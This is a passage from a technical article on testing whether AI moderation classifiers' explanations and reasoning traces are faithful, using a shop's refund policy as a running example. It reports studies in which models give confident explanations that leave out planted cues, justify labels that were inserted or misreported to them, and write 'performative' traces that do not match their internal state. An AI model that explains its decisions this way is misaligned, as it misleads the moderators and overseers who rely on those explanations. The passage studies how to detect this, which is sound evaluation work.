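In an experiment by Hoover and colleagues, DynaGuard's explanations helped another model correct 32 answers. The experiment measured whether the new answers followed the instructions, which tests whether the feedback is useful. To also test whether the explanations are faithful, one would have to run DynaGuard on the corrected answers and count how many it still flagged for the same reason.

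### How many cases are enough

A single refund message can expose a fault, but it can't show how often explanations are right. For a percentage p measured on n randomly chosen cases, the 95% interval extends about this far on either side:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If 72 of 200 labels change after rule removal, p is 0.36 and the margin is 1.96 × √(0.36 × 0.64 / 200) = 0.067, or about 7 points. The true rate could plausibly be from 29% to 43%. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases, so 800 cases would reduce it to just over 3 points. With only 50 cases, it would be 13 points.

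The formula gives margins of error of about 15 points for Qwen3-4B's 64%, 7 for the reasoning version's 82% and 9 for DynaGuard's 36%, based on the estimated numbers of flagged violations. The gap between Qwen3-4B and DynaGuard is too wide to be chance, but its size is uncertain. The drop in DynaGuard's accuracy after shuffling is more certain, because with 2,000 cases the margin on each figure is about 2 points.

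The simple formula is unreliable for percentages near 0 or 100 and can produce limits below zero. The Wilson interval, which Sadhu and colleagues use for their benchmark, is more reliable for these percentages. When the rule became permissive, 7.1% of 182 labels changed, and the Wilson interval for that figure runs from about 4% to 12%.

The formula assumes the cases are independent. If 100 of the shop's 200 replies come from the same bot template with different dates, they contain far less information than 100 different replies. Sadhu and colleagues allow for this by counting each set of four related cases as one.

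Repeating the test on the same cases doesn't reduce sampling error. Li and colleagues ran five models 15 times each on 100 cases from each of two datasets and reported margins of at most 1.34 points. Those margins measure how much the output varies from run to run. For a classifier that is right 72% of the time, the choice of 100 cases adds almost 9 points of uncertainty.

### A template for the results

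An operator who reports "our explanations are 90% faithful" has told the reader almost nothing. The shop's report could look like this, with invented results:

We tested version 3.1 of the classifier in direct-inference mode, with a threshold of 0.5, against version 12 of the policy, which has three rules. The sample was 200 flagged replies chosen at random from June, and a moderator confirmed that each broke rule 2 and no other rule. On average, 6 of a reply's 41 words were marked. Deleting the marked words lowered the score by 0.58, compared with 0.09 for deleting six random words, 0.04 for deleting only the date phrase, and 0.17 for keeping only the marked words. Deleting rule 2 changed 72 of the 200 labels to pass (36%, interval 29% to 43%), while deleting rule 1 left 197 at violation. Raising the limit to 365 days changed 31 to pass (16%, interval 11% to 21%), although all the orders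 were less than a year old. When we shuffled the rules, 186 replies kept their label, and 179 of those cited the right rule. In a second run with the order unchanged, 198 kept their label. When we removed the promise from the replies, 191 passed, and a moderator found that all 191 obeyed the policy. When we instead corrected the date to last week, 38 passed.

The marked words as a whole do well in this report, far better than random ones. The rest of the report suggests that the classifier reacts mostly to promises of a refund and only slightly to the date or the limit. The shop could keep using "Flagged under rule 2" as a pointer for the bot and its moderators. It should stop telling sellers that the software removed their post because of the order's age, and it should fix the classifier before anyone rewords rule 2.

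The results hold only for the version the shop tested, because El Kacemi and colleagues found that a change in training can make explanations worse without affecting accuracy. The shop should save the 200 cases and rerun them whenever it retrains the classifier or changes the policy, with a new moderator check for any rule whose meaning has changed.

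## Testing explanations written in free text

The shop can't test the explanation "The reply promises a refund on an order that is more than 60 days old" by deleting the reason from the message, because the message doesn't contain the words "more than 60 days old". The shop can still check what the explanation implies about other messages, such as one that makes the same promise about a recent order.

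### What ratings measure

Asking people or a language model to rate explanations is easier, but ratings measure how plausible the explanations sound. If the classifier that applies the 60-day limit and the one that flags every refund both write the sentence above, a rater has no reason to score the two explanations differently.

Raters also respond to persuasion. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o argued for and against answers to commonsense questions, and people rated each answer's plausibility from 1 to 5. On two sets of questions, arguments in favour raised the average rating of wrong answers by 0.47 and 0.45 points, while arguments against lowered the average rating of correct answers by 1.39 and 1.08 points. Ratings from language models shifted in the same directions.

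An explanation that sounds self-critical can also mislead a rater. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models tried to identify a teenager's writing, then explained their choices after being told the answer. DeepSeek V4 used a word such as "stereotype" in 68 of 114 sessions, far more often than any other model. Yet it had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence when it judged the texts blind.

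Some studies compare explanations with ones that people wrote, which has the same weakness. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues built a system to explain VisualBERT's answers about pictures. A version trained only on human explanations came closer to human wording than the full system did, scoring 0.57 out of 1 against 0.33. But the full system followed changes in VisualBERT's answers much better, scoring 40.2 out of 100 against 11.4.

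Raters who know the subject can still catch an explanation that is unclear or wrong about the message. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that technical language may convince a layperson when a doctor would notice the mistake. But *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that plausible reasons show that a model can generate reasons, not that it can explain its decision.

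### Predicting the label on altered messages

Simulatability is how well an observer can predict a model's output. If an explanation tells the observer something about the classifier, it should improve those predictions. The shop could test this in three steps:

1. Give an observer the policy, the original message, its label and an altered message, and ask what label the classifier will give the altered one.
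2. Ask again with the explanation added. The observer can be a person or a language model.
3. Run the classifier on the altered message and compare its label with both predictions.

The simulatability gain is the observer's accuracy with the explanation minus the accuracy without it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide this by the largest gain possible:

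normalised gain = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

A value of 1 means that the explanation made every prediction correct, 0 means that it didn't help, and a negative value means that it misled the observer.

Suppose the shop's classifier flags any promise that uses the word "refund". The shop tests two explanations of the original label:

- A: "It promises a refund."
- B: "It promises a refund on an order more than 60 days old."

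The predictions might be:

| Altered reply | Classifier's label | No explanation | With A | With B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Your order is from last Tuesday, so I'll refund it today. | violation | pass | violation | pass |
| Your order is from yesterday, so I'll refund it now. | violation | pass | violation | pass |
| Your order is from January, but I'll refund it today. | violation | violation | violation | violation |
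| Your order is from March, so it is past our limit. | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Your order is from March, but you'll have your money back today. | pass | violation | violation | violation |
| Your order is from last Tuesday and will arrive tomorrow. | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| **Correct predictions** | | **3 of 6** | **5 of 6** | **3 of 6** |

Explanation A has a normalised gain of (0.83 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.67. B has a gain of 0 because it only repeats what the observer already expected from the policy, though a moderator would probably prefer it for citing the whole rule. The "money back" reply shows that A isn't quite right either, since the classifier reacts only to the word "refund".

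The result depends heavily on which altered messages the shop tests. If it had tested only replies about old orders, A and B would have scored the same.

A good score shows that the explanation contains information about the classifier's behaviour on messages like these, but not that the classifier used the stated reason. If every late refund in the test began with an apology, a classifier that reacted to apologies would give the same labels as one that applied the limit.

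### How well explanations predict behaviour

The best evidence in favour of models' own explanations comes from Mayne and colleagues. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases about subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. The two cases in a pair usually differed in no more than two details, such as a patient's age. All the cases came from real datasets, which avoids the unnatural text that deletion produces. Five other models predicted the tested models' answers. The explanations improved these predictions for all 18 models, with normalised gains of 11% to 37%.

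Despite these averages, about 6% to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose to let the car continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

Random variation explains some of the shortfall, because nobody can perfectly predict a model that answers the same question differently on different runs. The measured normalised gain for Qwen3-32B was 36%, but even an observer who always knew the model's most likely answer would have reached only 78%. The study also varied whether the explanation came before or after the answer, so its figures don't isolate explanations written after the answer.

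Free-text explanations seem to raise people's confidence more than their accuracy. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to altered yes-or-no questions. With explanations, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Some participants dropped a correct prediction because of a convincing detail in the explanation that had no bearing on GPT-4's next answer. This is a concern for operators because a moderator who feels surer about the classifier may check it less.

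The kind of explanation can matter a great deal. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared explanations that models wrote themselves with verbalised feature attributions, which are sentences reporting the parts of the input that most influenced an answer. Three models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini then predicted their answers to 1,204 follow-up questions about the same passages, with and without an explanation of the first answer. The table gives the change in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points:

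| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential sentence, in a fixed template | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| That sentence plus influential words | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Influential words only | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Influential evidence, rewritten fluently by GPT-4o-mini | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Model's own explanation, after its answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
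| Model's own step-by-step reasoning, before its answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

Explanations written after the answer are closest to what a label-first classifier produces, and they helped far less than quoting one influential sentence. The fluent rewrites did even worse, so an operator that has measured which parts of a message matter should probably report them in a plain template. Some of the large gain from step-by-step reasoning may come from leaked answers, because one of the printed traces already discusses the follow-up question.

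This ranking may not hold for moderation, because the follow-ups were different questions about the same passage rather than small changes to one message. In Hong and Roth's study of yes-or-no questions, explanations written after the answer helped model predictors slightly more than step-by-step reasoning did. The stronger predictor gained only about half as much as the weaker one, because it already predicted well without help. An operator should therefore choose the observer and the altered messages before looking at any results.

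Explanations do worst when the cause is something a model would not normally offer as a reason. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) added a sentence to multiple-choice questions. It said that an expert had concluded that a particular wrong answer was right. This made three small models choose that answer 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When asked afterwards why they had chosen it, three of the four models tested attributed their answer to the expert in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%. Someone reading an explanation that left out the expert would have had no reason to expect a different answer without the added sentence.

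Mayne and colleagues object that such tests become less informative as models improve, because the planted cue doesn't change stronger models' answers. The objection is fair when the tests are used to rank the latest models, but the shop can check whether a cue works on its small, fast classifier, for instance by adding "A senior moderator has already flagged this" to harmless replies. If the labels change, the shop can count how many explanations mention the senior moderator.

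### Forcing the opposite label

A label-first classifier will usually explain whatever label comes before the explanation. The shop can exploit this by writing the label itself. For the refund message, its software would insert "pass" where the classifier would have written "violation, rule 2", then let the classifier continue with an explanation. Three continuations are possible:

- "The order is within the 60-day limit." The classifier has made up a fact to fit the label.
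- "The reply is polite and helpful." The text avoids the evidence.
- "The order is from March, so the refund breaks rule 2." The text contradicts the inserted label and fits the message.

If explanations of inserted labels are as confident as those of the classifier's own labels, the explanations follow the label regardless of the evidence. The shop should use clear cases, because there may be honest reasons for either label when a message is borderline. It should also insert the label the classifier chose, to control for any effect of inserting a label.

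This is a proposed test for moderation classifiers, though researchers have done similar things for other purposes. Nghiem and colleagues had models explain incorrect hate-speech labels, but used the results as training data. Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, told models to convince an audience that a wrong answer was right. GPT-4's arguments raised people's average rating of how convincing the wrong answers were from 2.96 to 3.53 out of 5. Those models were instructed to persuade, so the shop should use its normal request for an explanation.

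Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, came closer by misreporting models' choices to them. Fifteen models chose the better of two chatbot responses, and Wu then thanked them for preferring the other one and asked why. Nine models accepted the false choice at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six did so 4% to 33% of the time. But when models had first given their choice without reasons, acceptance rose significantly in four models. DeepSeek-R1's rate went from 1.5% to 51.7%. A classifier in direct-inference mode also gives only a label, so its explanation has no earlier reasons to contradict. In Wu's experiment with people, 50 human annotators failed to notice 91% of swapped choices.

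A model can even explain a choice that random sampling made. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers told a model to secretly choose one of ten options. Nothing in the model's state fixed a choice, and its later answers were spread across all ten. Once random sampling had picked an option, the model's explanations matched it.

A classifier that justifies both labels may still give true reasons when it chooses the label itself. But it would explain a wrong label just as confidently, so moderators shouldn't treat a confident tone as evidence that the label is right. A classifier that contradicts the inserted label has passed a useful test, because its explanation depends on the message. But it may have used "March" only in writing the explanation, after choosing the label from "refund" alone.

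### Comparing with an outsider's explanation

A good prediction score could come from general knowledge of the task. To check this, the shop can ask a different model to explain the same labels, given the policy, the message and the label. It then gives these explanations to the same observer, with the same altered messages, and compares how much each set of explanations improves the observer's predictions. The two sets should be similar in length so that neither has an advantage from containing more detail.

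Mayne and colleagues made this comparison using explanations from models in other families that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations had normalised gains of 30.2% to 35.9%, depending on the family, and the other models' explanations had gains of 28.0% to 33.2%. The models' own explanations had higher gains in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, even when the other model was stronger.

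Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that a model has special knowledge of its decisions, because it writes the explanation by the same process as the answer and keeps no separate record of how it decided. The models' consistent lead over outsiders suggests that they do have a little. Some of that lead could come from reasoning traces that the outsiders didn't receive, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't write such traces, also led by 1.7 points. Still, outsiders achieved 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of what made the explanations useful was available to anyone with the case and the answer. REALGUARD's text-only decoder came similarly close to the version that also received the classifier's vectors.

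The difference is larger for step-by-step reasoning. In Hong and Roth's comparison of explanation types, Llama's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of the other models' answers by an average of 18.2, so about three-quarters of the benefit carried over to models that hadn't written the reasoning.

If the outsider does equally well on the shop's messages, the classifier's own text has added no special knowledge in that test, though both explanations could still be right. When a classifier applies the policy correctly, an outsider can predict its labels by reading the policy, which leaves little for the classifier to add. The shop should therefore include messages on which the classifier is known to depart from the policy, such as prompt refunds that it flags. For the table of altered replies, an outsider would probably write explanation B. If the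 classifier wrote A, its advantage over the outsider would come entirely from the two recent orders.

### Checking the named concepts inside the classifier

None of these tests looks at how the classifier computed its label. Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroFaith*, check whether the concepts an explanation names affect the computation. Their version for classification works like this:

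1. A language model lists the concepts that the explanation gives as reasons. For explanation B, these might be "promise of a refund" and "old order".
2. For each concept, the researchers average the model's internal state over texts that contain the concept, and subtract the average over texts that don't. The difference is a vector, c, that represents the concept.
3. They run the model on the original text again while subtracting more and more of this vector, and record the probability p of the original label:

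h ← h − λc, with λ going from 0 to 1

p = β₀ + β₁λ

Here h is the internal state and β₁ is the slope, which measures how fast the probability changes as the concept disappears. If the slope is not statistically significant, the concept counts as unimportant.

4. The explanation's score is the share of its named concepts that matter.

For the classifier that flags every refund, removing "promise of a refund" should lower the probability of "violation", and removing "old order" should not change it. Explanation A would score 1 and explanation B would score 0.5. The published formula counts positive slopes, but removing a genuine reason should lower the probability, so anyone who reuses the method should check the sign of the slope.

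Bhan and colleagues tested four models that sorted news articles by topic and legal clauses by type, then explained their answers. The average scores were:

| Model | News, correct answers | News, wrong answers | Legal, correct answers | Legal, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 54.6% | 65.1% | 58.9% | 40.5% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 96.0% | 92.3% | 56.0% | 58.3% |
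| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 74.0% | 72.4% | 53.0% | 31.6% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 86.6% | 84.1% | 94.8% | 84.4% |

The same nine-billion-parameter model scored 96% on news and 56% on legal clauses, so an operator can't assume a good result on one task will hold for another. Larger models weren't reliably better. The figures cover only explanations whose concepts the researchers could detect in a model's internal state, and may not apply to vaguer explanations.

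A simpler version of NeuroFaith checks only whether a concept from the explanation is present in the model's internal state. For example, a model asked to name the country of the director of the film *Persona* might first identify Ingmar Bergman. When models answered such two-step questions correctly, the intermediate name in their explanation appeared in their internal state 48% to 69% of the time. In the other cases, the model may have reached the answer by another route, and even when the name was present, the model may not have used it.

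Bhan and colleagues also trained a detector to recognise unfaithful explanations from the model's internal state, with an F1 of 61% to 75%. At those scores, the detector might help a shop choose which explanations to review, but it couldn't certify that an explanation is faithful. Adjusting the internal state on the two-step questions made 8% to 11% of the unfaithful explanations faithful.

Another risk is that subtracting almost any vector would change the label. Eftekharizadeh found a direction in one model's internal state that identified the planted expert's answer very accurately, and altering the state along it had a large effect. But a direction built in the same way from scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of that effect. A random direction of similar shape had a much smaller effect, so comparing against it would not have exposed the problem. NeuroFaith's significance test checks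 whether removing a concept has an effect, not whether it has more effect than removing a direction built from scrambled labels.

The shop could add that control by building the "old order" vector from replies about old and recent orders that are otherwise alike, then building a second vector after shuffling which replies count as old. Only the difference between their effects would support the claim that the order's age influenced the label. Even then, the score covers only the concepts that the explanation names. If the classifier also reacted to the word "mosque" and the explanation left this out, it could still score 1.

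## What a full reasoning trace adds and where it also falls short

A reasoning trace can influence the label, unlike an explanation written after it. Operators who turn reasoning on may want more accurate labels, evidence of how the classifier reached them, or a written argument that a reviewer can dispute step by step. They can get one of these without the others. For example, a trace for the refund message might give a sound argument for a label that the classifier would have given without it.

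### Accuracy on standard safety tests

Na trained two versions of Llama 3.2, with 1.24 billion parameters, on 127,465 conversations with labels and reasoning traces. The data came from the developers of GuardReasoner, a classifier that reasons in writing. One version learned to write the trace and then the labels, while the other learned to write only the labels. Over three training runs each, the average F1 was 81.35% with reasoning and 81.42% without. The standard deviation between runs was up to 0.4 points, so the two results are indistinguishable.

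More training on traces raised the score only slightly. GuardReasoner's own one-billion-parameter version, which had an extra training stage that favoured traces ending in the right label, scored 82.05%. Na's encoder, LeanGuard, can't write a trace and scored 82.90%. Comparing these two scores doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because LeanGuard is also a newer kind of model.

An operator that blocks messages automatically needs to keep false alarms rare. With the threshold set to flag only 1% of harmless messages, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of the harmful ones, while the reasoning classifier caught 10.1%. The reasoning classifier's scores bunch near 0 and 1, so a harmless message that it flags by mistake scores about as high as a clear violation. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) describes the same trade-off in safety and hallucination detection, where reasoning improved accuracy but could reduce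 the share of true cases caught under a strict limit on false alarms.

Reasoning may not account for the whole gap between 44.8% and 10.1%, since the two classifiers differ in other ways. The result also depends on the score used. Na used the probability of the "harmful" token after a trace. Generating several traces per message and using the share that end in "harmful" might rank the messages better, but the operator would have to pay for the extra traces.

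Training a model to explain first can lower its accuracy. In *ExPO-HM*, Mei, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which reads images and text, to detect hateful memes. The version that gave its label directly had F1 scores of 75.0%, 78.1% and 75.6% on three datasets. The best scores from three standard ways of training it to explain first were 74.5%, 76.8% and 73.2%.

Mei and colleagues then redesigned the training. They trained the model on a manual of policy categories and on naming the type of attack and its target before training it on yes-or-no labels. They also rewarded explanations that left the model confident in the right label. F1 rose to 81.1%, 82.3% and 78.7%. The direct version was not trained on the manual, so writing explanations may not account for all of the improvement.

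### Accuracy on unfamiliar policies

Reasoning has more to offer when a policy differs from what the classifier learned in training. Sreedhar and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on WildGuardMix, a set of ordinary safety examples, and tested it on two sets of custom policies. DynaGuardrail, which is separate from DynaGuard, covers general safety, prompt injection, and bans on tax and financial advice. CoSA has policies that can contradict the training data, for example by allowing slurs in a game or graphic descriptions in legal work. The table gives F1 in per cent:

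| Training and mode | Standard safety | DynaGuardrail | CoSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 83.2 | 87.1 | 81.8 |
| Full traces | 84.1 | 87.6 | 88.2 |
| One-sentence traces | 84.1 | 87.6 | 83.7 |
| Both kinds of example, reasoning off | 84.7 | 87.7 | 83.2 |
| Both kinds of example, reasoning on | 84.6 | 87.0 | 86.5 |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison because the same trained model produced both. Reasoning made no real difference on standard safety or DynaGuardrail, but it raised F1 on CoSA by 3.3 points. The size of that gain is uncertain because CoSA scores varied by one or two points between repeated runs. One-sentence traces were enough for the standard tests but lost most of the gain on CoSA.

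Traces may also reduce the number of training examples an operator needs. With 5,000 examples, the reasoning model matched the one trained on the full dataset. After 50 rounds of training on only 500 examples, it still reached 82.8% on standard safety. An operator could plausibly collect 500 examples, but would need a trace for each. The main results don't include a label-only model trained on the same 500 or 5,000 examples, so it is unclear how much of this efficiency comes from the traces. Na's label-only encoder also needed less data than expected, reaching 81.43% with a quarter of the GuardReasoner conversations.

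Reasoning made little difference to DynaGuard's scores, which seems at first to contradict Sreedhar and colleagues. Hoover and colleagues report an average F1 across seven test sets of 79.7% with reasoning and 78.4% without, a gap of 1.3 points. On DynaBench, which has the custom policies, the gap was only 0.6 points. Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026), whose *AdaGuard* is a different classifier from the one by Feng and colleagues, ran DynaGuard on their own custom policies, where it scored 79.4% with reasoning and 79.6% without.

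But DynaGuard had trained on thousands of custom policies, so such policies were no longer unfamiliar to it. Hoover and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on custom policies alone. Adding traces and reinforcement learning hardly changed its F1 on DynaBench, which went from 75.9% with labels only to 75.4%. On WildGuard's ordinary safety cases, which were new to the model, F1 rose from 53.2% to 68.0%. The reinforcement learning may explain part of that rise, but both studies found the larger gain where the test differed most from the training.

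GuardReasoner is an exception, because it scored lower with reasoning. Its eight-billion-parameter version, which was trained to reason about standard harms, scored 22.0% on DynaBench with reasoning and 51.1% without. Perhaps its traces covered the harms it had trained on rather than the operator's rules. An operator can't assume that reasoning will help with a new policy, even though it made Qwen3-4B respond better to a deleted rule in the rule-removal test.

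### Learning when to reason

If reasoning helps with some rules and not others, a classifier could learn which rules those are. AdaGuard, by Kazemi Rad and colleagues, first predicts whether each rule will be hard to apply to a message. It writes a trace only for the rules it predicts will be hard, so one reply can contain reasoning about rule 2 and only a label for rule 1.

During training, whenever the model chose to reason about a rule, the researchers also made it label the same case without reasoning. They then rewarded it according to what the reasoning had changed:

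| Direct label | Label after reasoning | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1.5 |
| Right | Right | 1.0 if the case was hard, 0.8 if it was easy |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.75 |
| Right | Wrong | −1.25 |

The difficulty ratings were based on how often three other models agreed on the label, and the rewards were adjusted using a separate judgement of the trace's quality. Without the comparison between direct and reasoned labels, the model soon wrote a trace for almost every rule.

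The Gemma 4 version had an F1 of 86.6% without reasoning on policies it hadn't trained on, and 88.2% when it reasoned about every rule. It also scored 88.2% when it selected which rules to reason about, and it selected only 32% of them. Nearly all the benefit came from hard cases. Reasoning barely changed the Nemotron version's scores on easy cases but raised its F1 on hard cases from 21.8% to 44.9%, which still left many of them wrong.

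Longer traces didn't help either. Kazemi Rad and colleagues ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b at three levels of reasoning effort. As the effort increased, its average output grew from 199 to 570 to 1,600 tokens, and its average F1 fell from 90.5% to 90.0% to 82.0%.

### What a second trace shows

If reasoning traces improve accuracy, they must have affected some labels, but equal accuracy with and without traces doesn't prove that they had no effect. Na tested for an effect by having the reasoning classifier write new traces for the same inputs and taking a majority vote of the resulting labels. The label changed on only 5.08% of inputs. Na concludes that the model has in effect decided before it reasons, and that the trace mostly justifies the decision.

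The argument compares two labels. Let ŷ₀ be the label the model would give from the message alone, and ŷ the label it gives after a trace. If

P(ŷ = ŷ₀) ≥ 1 − ε

then the trace can correct a wrong first label in at most a share ε of cases. Na takes the 5.08% as an estimate of ε. But resampling never produces ŷ₀. It compares the label after one trace with the labels after other traces.

Suppose the shop's classifier can't judge an order's age directly and passes the refund message when it has to answer at once. With reasoning on, it calculates every time that an order from March 31 is 62 days old on June 1, and answers "violation". Ten new traces would all give the same label, even though the classifier would have passed the message without the calculation.

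AdaGuard's training provides the more direct comparison. Near the end of training, on the rules that the Gemma version selected for reasoning, the trace corrected a wrong direct label in about 23% of cases and replaced a right one with a wrong one in about 17%, so the labels with and without reasoning differed about 40% of the time. Some of these differences are random because both labels were sampled, and the model had selected these rules as hard. But 40% is far above 5%, and corrections and new mistakes nearly balanced, which shows how traces can change many labels with little effect on accuracy.

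*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* repeats the resampling experiment with a three-billion-parameter classifier that reads text and images. With five traces per case, the labels differed in 2.5% of comparisons for text and 7.8% for images. Trace length had almost no correlation with whether the label was correct (−0.03). This is only weak evidence that length makes no difference, because a model may write more about harder cases, and their difficulty could cancel out the benefit of longer reasoning. The paper describes these results as evidence about what reasoning adds, not as a controlled comparison.

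Resampling the trace can still show that the classifier is unstable. If new traces change the label for 30% of refund messages, nobody should present one of those traces as the reason for the label. If they change the label for only 2%, the labels are stable, but the shop still doesn't know whether they depend on the trace.

### Looking for the label before the trace ends

Na also fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's internal state, to recognise the harmful label at the point where the model gives it. He then applied the probe to earlier points in the trace. Its average confidence in "harmful" was about 0.67 near the start and 0.67 at the label, which he takes as a sign that the label was fixed before the model wrote the reasoning.

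A probe like this may pick up the subject of the message. In the shop's case, the state could contain "promise of a refund" throughout, and the probe would give a steady reading even if the label depended on a date the model had not yet worked out. An average can also stay flat while individual cases move in opposite directions. A stronger test would use pairs of messages on the same subject with different correct labels, such as refunds on old and recent orders.

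In longer traces, a simple probe can miss the answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on multiple-choice questions. Linear probes predicted the final answer little better than chance. A probe that combines the states from many tokens worked better, as did forced answering, which cuts off the trace and makes the model choose immediately. In a third method, another model read the trace so far and reported whether it indicated an answer.

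On general-knowledge questions, the first two methods could often predict the answer near the start, long before the third method, which read the text, could. The models were writing as if they were still working out the answer. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues quantified this mismatch, with 0 meaning that the text kept pace with the internal state. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.417 on general knowledge and 0.012 on science, and for GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227.

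If classifiers behave similarly, a trace for an obvious threat has little effect on the label, while a trace for a rule with several conditions may help determine it. The shop could check this with forced answering, which needs no access to the classifier's internal state. It would cut the trace for the refund message before the first word, then after each sentence, and ask for the label each time. If the label is already "violation" before the first word, the written calculation of the order's age didn't cause it.

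Another test is to edit the trace and see whether the label changes. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls a trace necessary if changing it changes the answer, and sufficient if the trace determines the answer. The shop could replace "62 days old" with "32 days old" in the trace, correct the sentences that follow to match, and have the classifier give its label immediately. If the label stays at "violation", it didn't depend on the calculation. Deleting a step is less reliable if the model can keep reasoning, because it may write the step again. *Thought Branches* (2025) accounts for this by generating many continuations from the same point and checking whether the removed content returns.

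The written trace can also contradict the model's internal state. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes a model whose written working leads to a value that matches none of the answer choices, although its internal state has already settled on an answer. A moderator who checked only the arithmetic would be checking a calculation the model hadn't used.

### Causes that traces leave out

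A trace can be correct at every step and still omit what changed the label. Researchers usually test for this by planting a cue, like the expert's opinion in Eftekharizadeh's experiment, and checking whether the trace mentions it. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews this work. Early experiments found that such cues systematically influenced models whose traces never mentioned them. A later study found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than their non-reasoning counterparts, but it tested only one type of cue, hints that invite the model to agree with the user.

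Searching a trace for the cue is an imperfect test. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that a model may mention a hint while checking its final answer even if the hint played no part in the reasoning. The paper also argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Every trace leaves things out, so an operator has to decide which omissions matter. A shop could reasonably accept a trace that doesn't mention the bot's friendly tone, but not one that leaves out the word "mosque" if that word had raised the score.

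Training a classifier to write better-looking traces could hide such a cause. If the shop's moderators found traces that mentioned a customer's religion and the shop trained the classifier not to write them, the traces might look better while the labels stayed biased. The shop should correct the labels instead of training on the traces, using pairs of messages in which only the religion differs.

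### Which rules need written steps

A trace can give a moderator an argument to check, even if it doesn't accurately describe how the classifier reached its label. This is most useful when the label depends on several facts that the moderator would otherwise have to work out again.

DynaGuard's errors suggest which rules those are. The largest version was wrong in 73.4% of the DynaBench cases designed around factual knowledge, 60.7% of those with multi-clause rules and 53.4% of those involving counting. A coin toss would be wrong 50% of the time. The model made no mistakes on the cases with very long texts. The 543 test cases cover 16 kinds of difficulty, or about 34 each if evenly spread, so a rate near 53% has a margin of error of roughly 17 points. Hoover and colleagues also don't specify the mode for these figures, so it is unclear whether reasoning makes such mistakes less common.

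Written steps would help in a different way with each of these:

- **Factual knowledge.** Suppose the shop forbids its bot to recommend recalled products. Reasoning can't supply a recall notice that the model has never received. But if the trace includes "this kettle has not been recalled", a moderator can look that up. The better remedy is to add the recall list to the classifier's input.
- **Several clauses.** Suppose rule 2 gains an exception for faulty goods that the customer reported within 30 days of delivery. A trace can take the order's age, the fault and the report date in turn, and a seller who appeals can dispute just the report date.
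- **Counting.** A total is easy to state and slow to check, unless the trace lists what the classifier counted.

Some violations are hard to understand without the reasoning that links them to the conversation. In one DynaBench case, a gym's bot must not reveal when members have appointments. It refuses a direct question about one member. The user then asks for slots before noon if that member has a session on August 15, and after noon otherwise. The bot offers two morning slots, which reveals that the member has a session that day. None of its replies mentions the session, so "The bot revealed a member's appointment" would puzzle a moderator. A trace can connect the condition in the request to the times in the reply.

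### A counting rule worked through

Suppose the shop adds the rule "Hand the conversation to a person when the customer asks for one a third time, and not before." The bot hands over a conversation after the customer's fifth message, and the classifier returns "violation" with the one-line explanation "The bot handed over after only two requests."

To check this, a moderator has to read the whole conversation and count. If the moderator counts three requests, the explanation doesn't show which one the classifier left out, or whether it simply miscounted. A trace could record the count like this:

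| Customer's message | Words | Request for a person? | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Where is my parcel?" | no | 0 |
| 2 | "Can I speak to someone?" | yes | 1 |
| 3 | "It was due on Monday." | no | 1 |
| 4 | "Is there anybody there?" | no | 1 |
| 5 | "I want a real person, please." | yes | 2 |

The moderator can go straight to message 4. If "Is there anybody there?" is a request for a person, the total is three and the bot was right to hand over. If it isn't, the label stands. The author of the policy also learns that the rule needs to define what counts as asking for a person.

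Software can check part of this record by confirming that the customer wrote the quoted words, that no message is missing and that the total rises by one at each "yes". The classifier could also answer only the question in the third column, once per message, and leave the software to add up the answers and produce the label. The label would then depend on the recorded answers by design, which no ordinary trace can guarantee. The record still wouldn't explain the individual answers, so a classifier that looked only for the words "speak" and "person" could produce this same table.

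The table is a record of the decision only if it comes from the run that produced the label. A table generated a week later might treat message 4 differently.

### Finding the step that mattered

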